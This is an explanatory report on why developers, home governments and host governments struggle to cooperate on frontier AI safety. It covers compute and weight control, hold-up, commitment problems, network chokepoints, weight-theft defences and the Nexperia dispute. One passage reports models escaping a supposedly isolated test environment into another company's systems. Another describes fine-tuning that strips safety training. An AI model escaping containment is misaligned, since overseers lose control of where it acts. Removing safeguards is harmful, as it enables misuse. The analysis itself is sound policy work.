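# Obstacles to international cooperation on AI safety between developers and host governments

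## Who has to cooperate with whom, and on what?

In international cooperation on AI safety, companies and governments in different countries work together to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They test the systems, guard them against theft, report accidents to one another and arrange ways of stopping a system that misbehaves. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China train these models, but the computers that run them are in more countries, and their users are in more still. A promise about a single model can therefore depend on parties under three or four legal systems.

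Four parties matter most. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to release it. The home government is the government of the country where that company is legally based. The host government is the government of a country where a foreign developer's computers are located or its model is stored. Infrastructure suppliers are the cloud, chip and data-centre companies that developers and governments depend on. A company can be both a developer and a supplier, as Google is, but the roles are usually separate. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI could trace.

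In a hypothetical case, a company in California trains a model and loads it onto servers in a Gulf state, which it rents from a cloud company. It sells the service to a ministry in Canberra, which uses it to draft letters and look for weaknesses in its own networks. The United States is the home government, the Gulf state is the host, and Australia is only a customer. Most countries are in Australia's position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls them "dependent states", in contrast to the two "producer states", the United States and China.

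The Gulf part of the story closely resembles a real arrangement. A US rule of July 2026 lets eight American companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, equip data centres in the United Arab Emirates with advanced chips without a licence for each purchase, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

### Weights, compute and hosted access

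Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes months of work and, for a frontier model, hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but copying them takes little more than storage and a fast connection. Anyone with enough compute and a usable copy (not an encrypted one without the key) can run the model without asking the developer.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control it. Large clusters need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can keep people away from them. Anyone with access can count the chips and measure their output. Very few firms can make them. Data, algorithms and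 trained models are much harder to withhold, because people can copy them without taking the original.

Control of compute is therefore mainly the power to stop a model from running. If someone cuts the electricity to the Gulf data centre, the model there stops, although the developer can load another copy elsewhere if it has spare capacity. Anyone who holds the weights can copy the model and keep running it wherever they have chips. A thief with no chips cannot use the weights today, but can store them and run the model after getting some.

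The Australian ministry has neither power. It has hosted access, meaning it uses the model over a network while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the provider can restrict, degrade or end such a service. That happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, a Californian developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. Customers abroad could not keep the models running themselves because they did not hold the weights.

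With open-weight models, by contrast, anyone can download, run and adapt the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. It also cannot rely on its built-in safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove such safeguards.

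The two kinds of access overlap a little, because some developers let paying customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Gomes also reports a 2024 experiment in which researchers used such a service to break the safety training of one of OpenAI's closed models, with ten examples and less than 20 cents. The difference is that OpenAI can withdraw or police a fine-tuning service.

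Applied to the invented case, these distinctions give each party a different set of powers.

| Party | Inspect | Copy | Alter | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (California) | The weights, its own software, its usage records | Yes | Yes, by retraining or replacing the model | Yes, wherever it hosts the model |
| Home government (United States) | What it can order the developer to hand over | Only through the developer | Only through the developer | Yes, by forbidding the service or the export |
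| Cloud company | Machines, power use, network traffic | Only if it can read the weights | Only if it can read the weights | Yes, on its own servers |
| Host government (Gulf state) | The building, and records it can demand from the cloud company | Only if it obtains readable weights | Only if it obtains readable weights | Yes, on its own territory |
| Ministry (Australia) | Its own questions and the answers | No | Its instructions, and fine-tuning if the developer sells it | Its own use only |

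Several of these entries could change depending on how well the developer has protected the weights while the chips are working on them and on the nationality of the cloud company, neither of which appears on a map. Protection during use matters because ordinary encryption covers only storage and transmission. Nationality matters because international law recognises a state's claim over its own nationals abroad, including companies, as well as over what happens on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls the claim over nationals a jurisdictional hook. If the cloud company is American, Washington can give orders to both the developer and the operator of the building. If it is a local firm, the host government has authority over both the operator and the site, and Washington's influence comes mostly from the supply of chips.

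Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often this matters. They used public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 to compile a list of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, accounting for 48% of the total investment value and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI purpose. These figures are rough, because investment is only a stand-in for computing power and the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects. The figures also describe legal claims, and Richardson and colleagues say that whether a claim becomes control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

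Laws and contracts do not always determine what happens to servers abroad, because a host government that promises not to interfere with them may still be unable to protect them. In March 2026, strikes on the UAE damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones. EnterpriseAM reports that in September the company said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept in only one of its zones there.

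### What the parties have to do together

The earliest stage for cooperation is testing before release, when someone other than the developer checks what a user could do with the model to cause harm. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten.

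Woodward and Rogoyski note that, for the comparison, the testers ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. Ordinary customers don't have this access, and only the developer can grant it. Without it, the Australian ministry would be measuring its hosted model and the model's filters together, no matter how many questions it asked.

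Everyone who handles the weights or the machines that store them has to help prevent theft. The developer decides which of its staff can access the files and who holds the encryption keys. The cloud company guards the servers. The host government polices the site and must not copy the weights itself. The developer's precautions achieve little if the cloud company's staff can walk out with an unencrypted disk.

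Reporting incidents is hard because the people who see the damage often don't know the cause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test with reduced safeguards, several of its models had escaped an environment it believed was isolated and entered the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment, which seems a more useful reading than the account in much of the press of models going rogue. But an outsider can reach that conclusion only after the developer has said what it switched off. If the same accident happened in the three-country case, the records might be on servers in the Gulf, the engineers who can interpret them in California and the damaged network in Canberra.

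The last task is being able to halt a system. Somebody needs the authority to order a halt, the technical means to do it quickly and some assurance that no other copy is running. The technical means exist for hosted models, as the withdrawal of June 2026 showed, but not for open-weight models already in circulation.

The switch that lets a developer halt a dangerous model is both a safety measure and a threat, because the developer or its home government could also use it to cut off the ministry for reasons unrelated to safety. Political scientists use the term "chokepoint" for a point in a network where one party can deny the others access, and good safety design tends to create some.

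### Where the compute is

The number of governments that could act as hosts depends on what one counts. In the best-known count, from Oxford, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) used the public listings of six large cloud providers in October 2023. It found 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres in one area) in 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, at least one region offered GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. China had 27 regions with GPUs, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52.

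These numbers show whether a type of chip is available in a place, but not how many chips are there. China leads the United States in these numbers, but most of its regions offered a chip from 2017 and none offered the newest one, which eight American regions had. The census also excludes the private clusters that companies build for themselves, and it goes out of date quickly. In October 2023 the UAE had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, so the hypothetical ministry's model could not have run there on these providers' public GPU services. Australia had nine regions, three of them with GPUs.

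The Oxford team repeated the exercise in 2025 with nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had hardware suited to training models and nine had hardware only for running them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development* puts the number of countries at 32 and reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of the 132 were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 in other countries. The host government and the US government both have some claim over each of these.

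Countries' shares of AI compute have to be estimated from chips. The latest estimate, dated 27 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and relies on customs records. By that estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Older figures of roughly 75% and 15% still circulate, and Abecassis and colleagues use them. Those figures are Epoch AI's estimates for May 2025 of shares of GPU cluster performance, which is a different quantity, so the difference between 15% and 10% is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

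Both pairs describe where chips are, not who owns or uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' ownership at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which may be numerous. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter analysis, estimates that about a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026 came from machines in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. A host government's power to shut chips down depends mainly on where they are, but the operator's nationality matters more when the United States issues an order to a cloud company.

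### Disagreement and distrust

Suppose the ministry's security staff think the model is too willing to write attack code, and the developer thinks its filters are good enough. This disagreement is about safety. It may be hard to resolve, but evidence can help. The two sides can commission a test, argue over the threshold and run a better test. For instance, Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error, which more tasks would narrow.

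Suppose instead that everyone agrees that the model is safe enough, the weights should stay encrypted, nobody should seize the servers, and the ministry should keep its service. The developer may still wonder whether the host government will ask to inspect the weights once the expensive machines are in the data centre. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take back. The ministry may wonder whether the US government will let the service continue next year. Testing the model would not settle either worry, because both concern what another party will do later, when its interests may have changed.

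The UAE's chip supply is a case of this second kind. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42, the country's two main AI computing companies, can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, unless the US agency in charge of export controls decides otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply through that agency's advisory-opinion process, but the rule does not specify what becoming a US company would involve. Even if the companies satisfied every American concern about how they guard the chips, they could still not know whether they can buy more after that date.

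The two problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. In June 2026 the American government said it was worried about the models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, and many foreign users may have shared that worry. They lost access along with everyone else, without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

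## Why can cooperation fail when both sides want safe systems?

Economists and political scientists studied promises of this kind for decades before frontier AI models existed, beginning with deals over mines and oil wells. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain, in which deals that foreign companies and host governments signed willingly later deteriorate. Before a company invests, it can still go to another country, so the government has to offer good terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't leave without losing it. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets as turning into hostages. Bargaining power passes to the government, which may then raise taxes, add conditions or, in extreme cases, take the mine.

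The government may have meant to keep the original terms, until a new minister noticed that the mine would keep operating even on much worse terms for its owner. Vernon developed this argument for natural resources, as Eden (2000) notes, and it applies only partly to data centres. The building, the cooling and the grid connection have to stay where they are, but the owner can remove the chips and ship them elsewhere if the host government lets them through customs.

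Another economist, Oliver Williamson, extended the problem to contracts in general. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he argued that much depends on asset specificity, meaning how much value an asset loses when its owner has to put it to its next-best use. A delivery van loses little, because any courier can drive it, while a power line to a single data centre loses nearly everything. Before such an investment, each party can choose among many partners, but afterwards they are stuck with each other. Since no contract covers every event, one of them may then find an excuse to reopen it, which makes hold-up possible. Williamson thought that only some people behave this way, but that it is hard to tell in advance who will.

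### A data centre in numbers

In a simplified version of the earlier example of the Californian developer and the Gulf state, the developer pays for the data centre. The project costs the developer 10 units and yields 16 over its life. The two sides agree that the developer will take 13 and the host government 3, so each comes out 3 ahead.

Once the developer has spent the 10, the most it can recover by walking away and selling or moving the equipment is 4. The host government can therefore demand 12 of the 16, because the remaining 4 is as much as the developer could get by refusing.

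| What happens | Developer | Host government |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not build | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, and the host keeps to the terms | 13 − 10 = 3 | 3 |
| It builds, and the host demands 12 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 12 |

If the host government breaks its word, it gains 9 and the developer loses 6. A developer that foresees this doesn't build, and both sides miss the 3 they would have had from cooperating. An honest host government therefore has a reason to want limits on its own ability to break its word.

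Now suppose the home government might respond with a cut-off, for instance by stopping the supply of new chips, and that the host would then lose 12. The host weighs a certain gain of 9 against this possible loss. If *p* is the probability that the home government acts, the threat deters the host only when 12*p* is greater than 9, which means *p* must be above 75 per cent. Few threats are that believable, and the host knows that a cut-off would also hurt the home country's own sellers and might offend an ally.

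In this calculation, the host keeps its extra 9 even after the cut-off. If it lost that too, and ended up 12 worse off than if it had kept its word, the threshold would fall to 9/21, or about 43 per cent. A heavier penalty also lowers the threshold. In the original calculation, a loss of 36 from the cut-off would reduce it to 25 per cent. But a country can lose 36 only if it already depends heavily on the country making the threat, and that dependence creates its own problem.

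### Dependence in the other direction

An economy that has reorganised itself around a foreign model is in the same position as the developer with the finished data centre. Suppose a country's companies and ministries spend 10 on retraining staff and rewriting software around a hosted model. The model is worth 16 to them, and they pay 3 for the service. If they lost it, the best substitute would be worth 4. The supplier can now charge them up to 12.

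The demand need not be for money or come from the supplier. The Economist argued in July 2026 that the American government, which already uses its allies' military dependence as leverage, could one day exploit their dependence on AI too. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, asked the magazine whether a country's factories would still run if America cut it off from models and data centres.

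How much the supplier can demand depends on what the country could use instead. If the country had its own data centres and a good open-weight model to run on them, its alternative would be worth 10 to it instead of 4. The supplier could then charge no more than 6, and the users would break even. The Economist recommends local data centres partly for this reason. It also raises the possibility of a swap in which a country offers data centres and developers promise it the same models that Americans get. In a 1983 article, Williamson compared arrangements like this to an exchange of hostages, because each side holds something the other would hate to lose.

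It is harder to say how exposed countries are today. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to take the danger seriously, but they describe it as a future one because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A ministry can get most of the security benefit by patching its computers, without any frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the exposure to grow as the models improve.

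### Why good intentions do not solve it

Cooperation can fail in these examples even if nobody misjudges anyone's motives. The political scientist James Fearon made this point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. He accepted two explanations. Leaders may have private information about their own strength or resolve, and gain by misrepresenting it. Or both sides may have all the information they need and see a deal that each prefers to war, but be unable to rely on it because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

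His main case is a state whose rival is growing stronger. Let *p*₁ be the rival's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its higher chance next year. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that both give to next year relative to this one. The declining state attacks now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose the rival's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6, δ is 0.9, and the war costs the declining state two years' worth of whatever is in dispute. The left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.02, so the declining state attacks. A permanent 60–40 split in its favour would have left both states better off than a war, but the rival would have had a strong incentive to abandon the split a year later. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack.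 Similarly, a developer that does not expect anyone to seize its weights may still refuse to place them abroad because it can foresee the terms of the next contract.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It claims that private information and, above all, commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. Disputes between developers and host governments are much smaller, and the parties have contracts and courts, which Fearon's states lack. But a host government can change the law that its courts apply, and a home government can override its own company's contracts, as the United States did in June 2026. Fearon's reasoning therefore fits best where a government is the party with a motive to break the deal.

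Fearon also describes concessions that themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if the parties cannot hand over the disputed thing in small enough pieces.

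A developer can install chips abroad a few thousand at a time and stop if the host misbehaves. Model weights are harder to hand over in stages, because half a set is close to useless and a complete set gives the holder the whole model. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of conflict. This seems right for weights, because the two sides could share the income from a model they can't split if anyone could make the holder keep paying.

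### Hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks rather than dealings between two parties. The systems that carry money and data around the world tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where the others already are. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks wanted cheaper and safer messages, but the network they built also gave governments a way to apply pressure.

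A government with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government can use a network hub to collect information (the panopticon effect) or to cut another country off (the chokepoint effect). For either, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies capable of giving the order. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. The United States and its European allies together met these conditions for bank messages. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell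 and Newman concluded that on the internet, the United States had the panopticon effect but not the chokepoint effect, because it could collect information from its own companies without asking any ally but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another country off.

The developer of a hosted AI model can monitor users through its usage records and cut them off by ending the service. American export-control law also provides a legal basis for ordering restrictions on access to models, which was missing for the internet.

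Models fit the theory less well in other respects. A ministry in Canberra gains little from other ministries using the same model, and it can change developers more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. But the leading developers are nearly all American or Chinese, so a customer who changes supplier may still depend on the same government. Cloud services and chips fit Farrell and Newman's theory better because they have few suppliers and require large fixed investments.

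### What nobody can hand back

Safety work involves sharing information, which can't be taken back once people have read it. By contrast, a government can return a data centre it has seized, and a supplier can refund a customer it has overcharged. In terms of the data-centre example, a developer that has disclosed a secret has made an investment with no resale value.

Vulnerabilities are the most awkward case. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model found critical vulnerabilities, by itself, in every major operating system and browser. Suppose the Californian developer gave the Gulf government a list like that so that it could protect its networks. Until everyone else had patched their systems, the government could also use the list to break into them. The developer might hesitate to share it even if the government had no such plan, and the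 host's own networks would stay open to attack in the meantime.

A developer can share only a model's test score with the host government while revealing little else, but the government can't check the score. Sharing the questions that got past the model's filters would let the government check it, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model could also use those questions as instructions.

Fearon's other explanation, private information, also applies here. Before the 1904 war with Russia, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians believed. Convincing the Russians might have led to a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim, and proving it would have revealed how Japan planned to win. A developer faces the same problem when it wants to show a host government how well it guards its weights, and so does the government when it wants to show the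 developer how well it guards the site. A full account of either side's defences would be useful to a thief.

Model weights are the extreme case. Even if a host government that copied them apologises, deletes the files and pays compensation, the developer will not know whether another copy exists.

### Reputation

Developers do build abroad, although the numerical example, taken literally, implies that they never would. American companies operated nearly a fifth of the foreign projects on Richardson and colleagues' list. One reason is that hosts want more than one data centre. A government that gains 9 by breaking its word to a developer loses 3 on each later project that goes elsewhere. If it expects to lose more than three such projects, and values later income as much as present income, it gains more by keeping its word. A government that is short of cash, or that expects to lose the next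 election, may value later income less.

The evidence from older industries is mixed. The obsolescing bargain appeared among foreign manufacturers in India, over fifteen years after restrictive legislation. Many governments later became more welcoming to foreign companies, and some scholars asked whether Vernon's theory was out of date. Eden and colleagues propose the political bargaining model as its successor.

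Fearon also uses the example of two gunslingers to show that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the victim of a betrayal survives it. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from an agreement to leave each other alone, but repeated dealings can't secure it because a dead man can't retaliate.

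By that standard, incident reports are a good place for developers and governments to begin. They are frequent, most are small, and a party that suspects abuse can send less next time. Handing over weights leaves less room to adjust, because a single leak can destroy most of the model's value to the developer. The theory therefore predicts steady cooperation on routine matters but very little on the most sensitive ones, even between parties that get on well.

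### How often chokepoints work

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, which introduces a book of responses to Farrell and Newman, Drezner (2020) accepts that control of a hub makes coercion more tempting, since a government needs fewer allies and does less harm to itself. He doubts that it makes coercion succeed more often. When he wrote, the first Trump administration's financial sanctions had brought no concessions from Iran or Venezuela. Russia's use of its gas pipelines against its neighbours had uneven results. China weakened its own leverage in the long term by withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010. Governments also misjudge their own strength. American measures nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, an outcome the US government had neither expected nor intended.

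These cases are a useful corrective, but they probably understate how much chokepoints matter, because researchers can't easily count threats that work so well that nobody tests them. Drezner also reports one success, in which American sanctions on third parties that dealt with Iran worked against European allies. That agrees with older research, which found that sanctions worked better between countries that did not expect to clash later. Australia may therefore have more reason than an adversary to worry that it would give in.

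Coercion can also damage cooperation when it fails, or even when no one attempts it. Drezner notes that countries that expect to be targets take precautions, as Europe did when it built the Galileo satellite-navigation system to avoid relying on American GPS. In AI, the obvious precaution is to run an open-weight model on local machines. No one abroad can then cut off the country's access to the model, but its developer also cannot switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous.

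### Oversight with the same switch

Many people support the purposes of both SWIFT cases, which were to trace terrorist money and restrain a nuclear programme. A host government's power to inspect or halt a model, like the developer's off switch, can serve safety but also give its holder leverage over the other side.

Suppose the Gulf government halts the model in its data centre because people are using it to attack hospitals. If it lets the model run again once the developer has fixed the fault, the halt is oversight. If it cites the attacks but lets the model run again only when the developer agrees to pay 12 instead of 3, the halt is hold-up. On the day of the halt, the developer can't tell which it is facing. It can check whether the order names a fault it can repair, and whether anyone outside the government can confirm the repair. Even then, the motives may be mixed, since officials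 can be sincerely worried about attacks and also glad of the leverage.

The developer could ask for a contract that forbids the host government from ever interrupting the data centre. If the host kept to it, the threat in the numerical example would disappear, but the host would also lose its means of stopping the attacks on the hospitals.

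## What can a host government do with compute and weights on its soil?

A host government can interrupt a data centre, hold up permits, obtain court orders, send inspectors, put pressure on local staff, replace the managers or send in the police. A promise never to interrupt the data centre would cover only the first of these powers. A developer can usually recover from a stopped model by loading another copy elsewhere, and it may be able to absorb higher costs, but it can't undo a leak of the weights. It therefore has most to fear from the powers that could give someone a readable copy.

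### Permits and electricity

Before a data centre opens, the host can impose large costs on the developer by delaying it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled a 100-megawatt site in the United States and estimated that opening a year late would cost more than $500 million over the site's life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. By the same model, a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. A ministry can cause such a delay without breaking any promise, by leaving an application for a grid connection unanswered. At this point a delay only raises the developer's costs, since there are no weights on the site yet and the developer can still build elsewhere. But large sites often open in stages, and at each later stage the host can delay a developer that has already paid for the earlier ones.

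Once the site is running, the host government can stop the model by cutting the electricity, though backup generators can keep it running until their fuel runs out. Disabling the cooling would also stop it, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. A power cut doesn't expose the weights, and the host can reverse it quickly. But it would also cut off any local banks and ministries that rent servers in the same building, so the threat is awkward to carry out.

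### Court orders and inspections

Many governments have lawful-access powers, which let them compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings warns that even close US allies may have lawful-access laws that don't fit American interests, and it plans to map how these laws differ between countries.

A court order to stop serving the model is likely to work, because the cloud company's employees in the country can carry it out and the court can punish them if they refuse. An order to hand over the weights works only if someone within the court's reach can read them. If the developer keeps the decryption keys in California, the cloud company can hand over only encrypted files. The court can then fine the company or close its local business, which is expensive but doesn't expose the weights.

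Customers' data is easier to expose. In the earlier example, the Australian ministry's questions about weaknesses in its own networks pass through servers in the Gulf, and the model has to process them in readable form. A court there could order the cloud company to keep and disclose whatever it can read, perhaps without telling the Australian government.

The risk an inspection poses depends on what the inspector can access. An inspector who counts the racks and reads the electricity meter can estimate the site's computing capacity without learning anything about the weights. Finding out which model is running, or whether its filters are on, requires access to the software. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, includes the separate management networks used to maintain the machines among the routes by which an intruder could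 send weights out. Developers therefore have the most reason to refuse the inspections from which a host would learn the most about safety.

### Staff, managers and police

A host government can pressure the staff who replace failed disks and restart machines, many of whom will be its citizens or residents. Officials can threaten a technician's visa or appeal to an employee's patriotism. Background checks may catch a thief, but they do little to stop an honest employee from following their own government's orders. If that employee has an administrator's login, they could copy the weights, and the developer may never find out. An employee who only replaces disks could disrupt the service, but any data they took would be encrypted.

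Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that regulators set standards for screening data centre staff, controlling entry and checking incoming hardware. It notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres abroad, and advises companies to at least find out who else rents space in them.

A government or court can also put new managers in charge of the local company that runs the site. The new managers can read whatever the old ones could, and they can stop the model with an ordinary instruction. Staff who would have resisted an intruder will probably obey. If the developer is slow to react, its systems may keep sending keys to the site.

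A host government that seizes a data center stops the model from running there and gains the chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200, two common AI chips, are portable enough to smuggle, according to Brookings, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. The government is less certain to get the weights, which are probably encrypted on disk. The readable copy is in the memory of the running machines and is lost when the power goes off. Police who cut the power during a raid could therefore destroy the only copy they might have been able to read. Engineers who quietly took over and kept the machines running would have a better chance of extracting the weights, unless the chips protect them even during use.

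### Theft without a loss

A government can't hand back copied weights as it can a seized factory, and the theft is also harder to notice. The developer still has its weights after someone copies them, and its service runs as before, so it may learn of the theft only when a suspiciously similar model appears elsewhere, if it learns of it at all.

Secrecy weakens deterrence. In the numerical example, the threat of a cut-off deterred the host only if the host thought a cut-off was more than 75 per cent likely. If there is an even chance that nobody notices the copying, the likelihood of a cut-off can't exceed 50 per cent, however determined the home government is.

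A stolen model loses commercial value as developers release better ones. But its ability to write attack code doesn't decline in the same way, although defenders may have patched some of the weaknesses it could exploit.

The size of the weight files helps the developer protect them. Frontier weights take up terabytes, as IAPS points out, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as an employee could with an idea for an algorithm. Copying one terabyte out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it takes about three months. In practice, the limit has to be higher for a busy service to answer its users. A traffic limit also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a drive.

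The usual scale for defences against weight theft comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises the method. Irregular is run by Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report. The researchers identified 38 ways of attacking, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defined five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of them. A system at level 1 can keep out only amateurs. One at level 3 is meant to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 is meant to withstand a state that has made the system a priority target.

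A host government that wanted the weights would belong at the top of this scale, and it would already have advantages that a foreign spy agency has to work for, such as the right to enter the building with a warrant. It is hard to judge whether any developer could keep it out. *Security* says that the level developers have reached is "not publicly stated anywhere", and that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. A developer that hasn't shown it can meet level 5 at home has little basis for promising to meet it in a rented building abroad.

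A developer that trains its models at home still exposes their weights to theft abroad if it serves customers from there, because answering questions requires the full weights. Brookings explains that developers have a commercial reason to serve models from sites near their users, while training can happen almost anywhere. It thinks governments should ask which workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. For instance, a developer could serve an older model from the Gulf and keep its newest one in the United States, though Gulf customers who pay for the newest model would get slightly slower answers.

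### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia, in an older part of the chip industry, shows how retaliation can work. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. Production could continue, but the minister could block or reverse the company's decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia needed approval to move operations, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions, as Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025) reported.

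The government's reason was that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appeared to be improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Members of Nexperia's board then went to a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government stresses that it had no part in those proceedings. Zhang's lawyers later told the court that he had been trying to guide the company through geopolitical trouble.

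China responded on 4 October, four days after the order, by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, Energy Daily reported. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* quotes the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit as saying that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The plant assembled and tested chips, while the wafers were made in Hamburg and Manchester. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that carmakers ran short of chips and Honda had to stop making some models. China lifted the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order and presented the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill.

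The ban probably helped to change the minister's mind, though Washington and Beijing struck a trade deal in the meantime, which may have mattered as much. Even so, the ban did not get Wingtech its company back, because the court's measures stayed in force. An independent court may have no reason to give way when a government retaliates against a ministry.

Nexperia has since split along national lines. The Chinese unit can't get wafers from Europe and has turned to local wafer makers, while the Dutch headquarters can't use the plants in China and is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026), and in August a Chinese court froze assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is claiming $2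 billion from Wingtech and others.

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw parts of one of its Chinese lawsuits. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Under one proposal, Wingtech would be left with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation, but the court-appointed officials deny trying to expropriate it.

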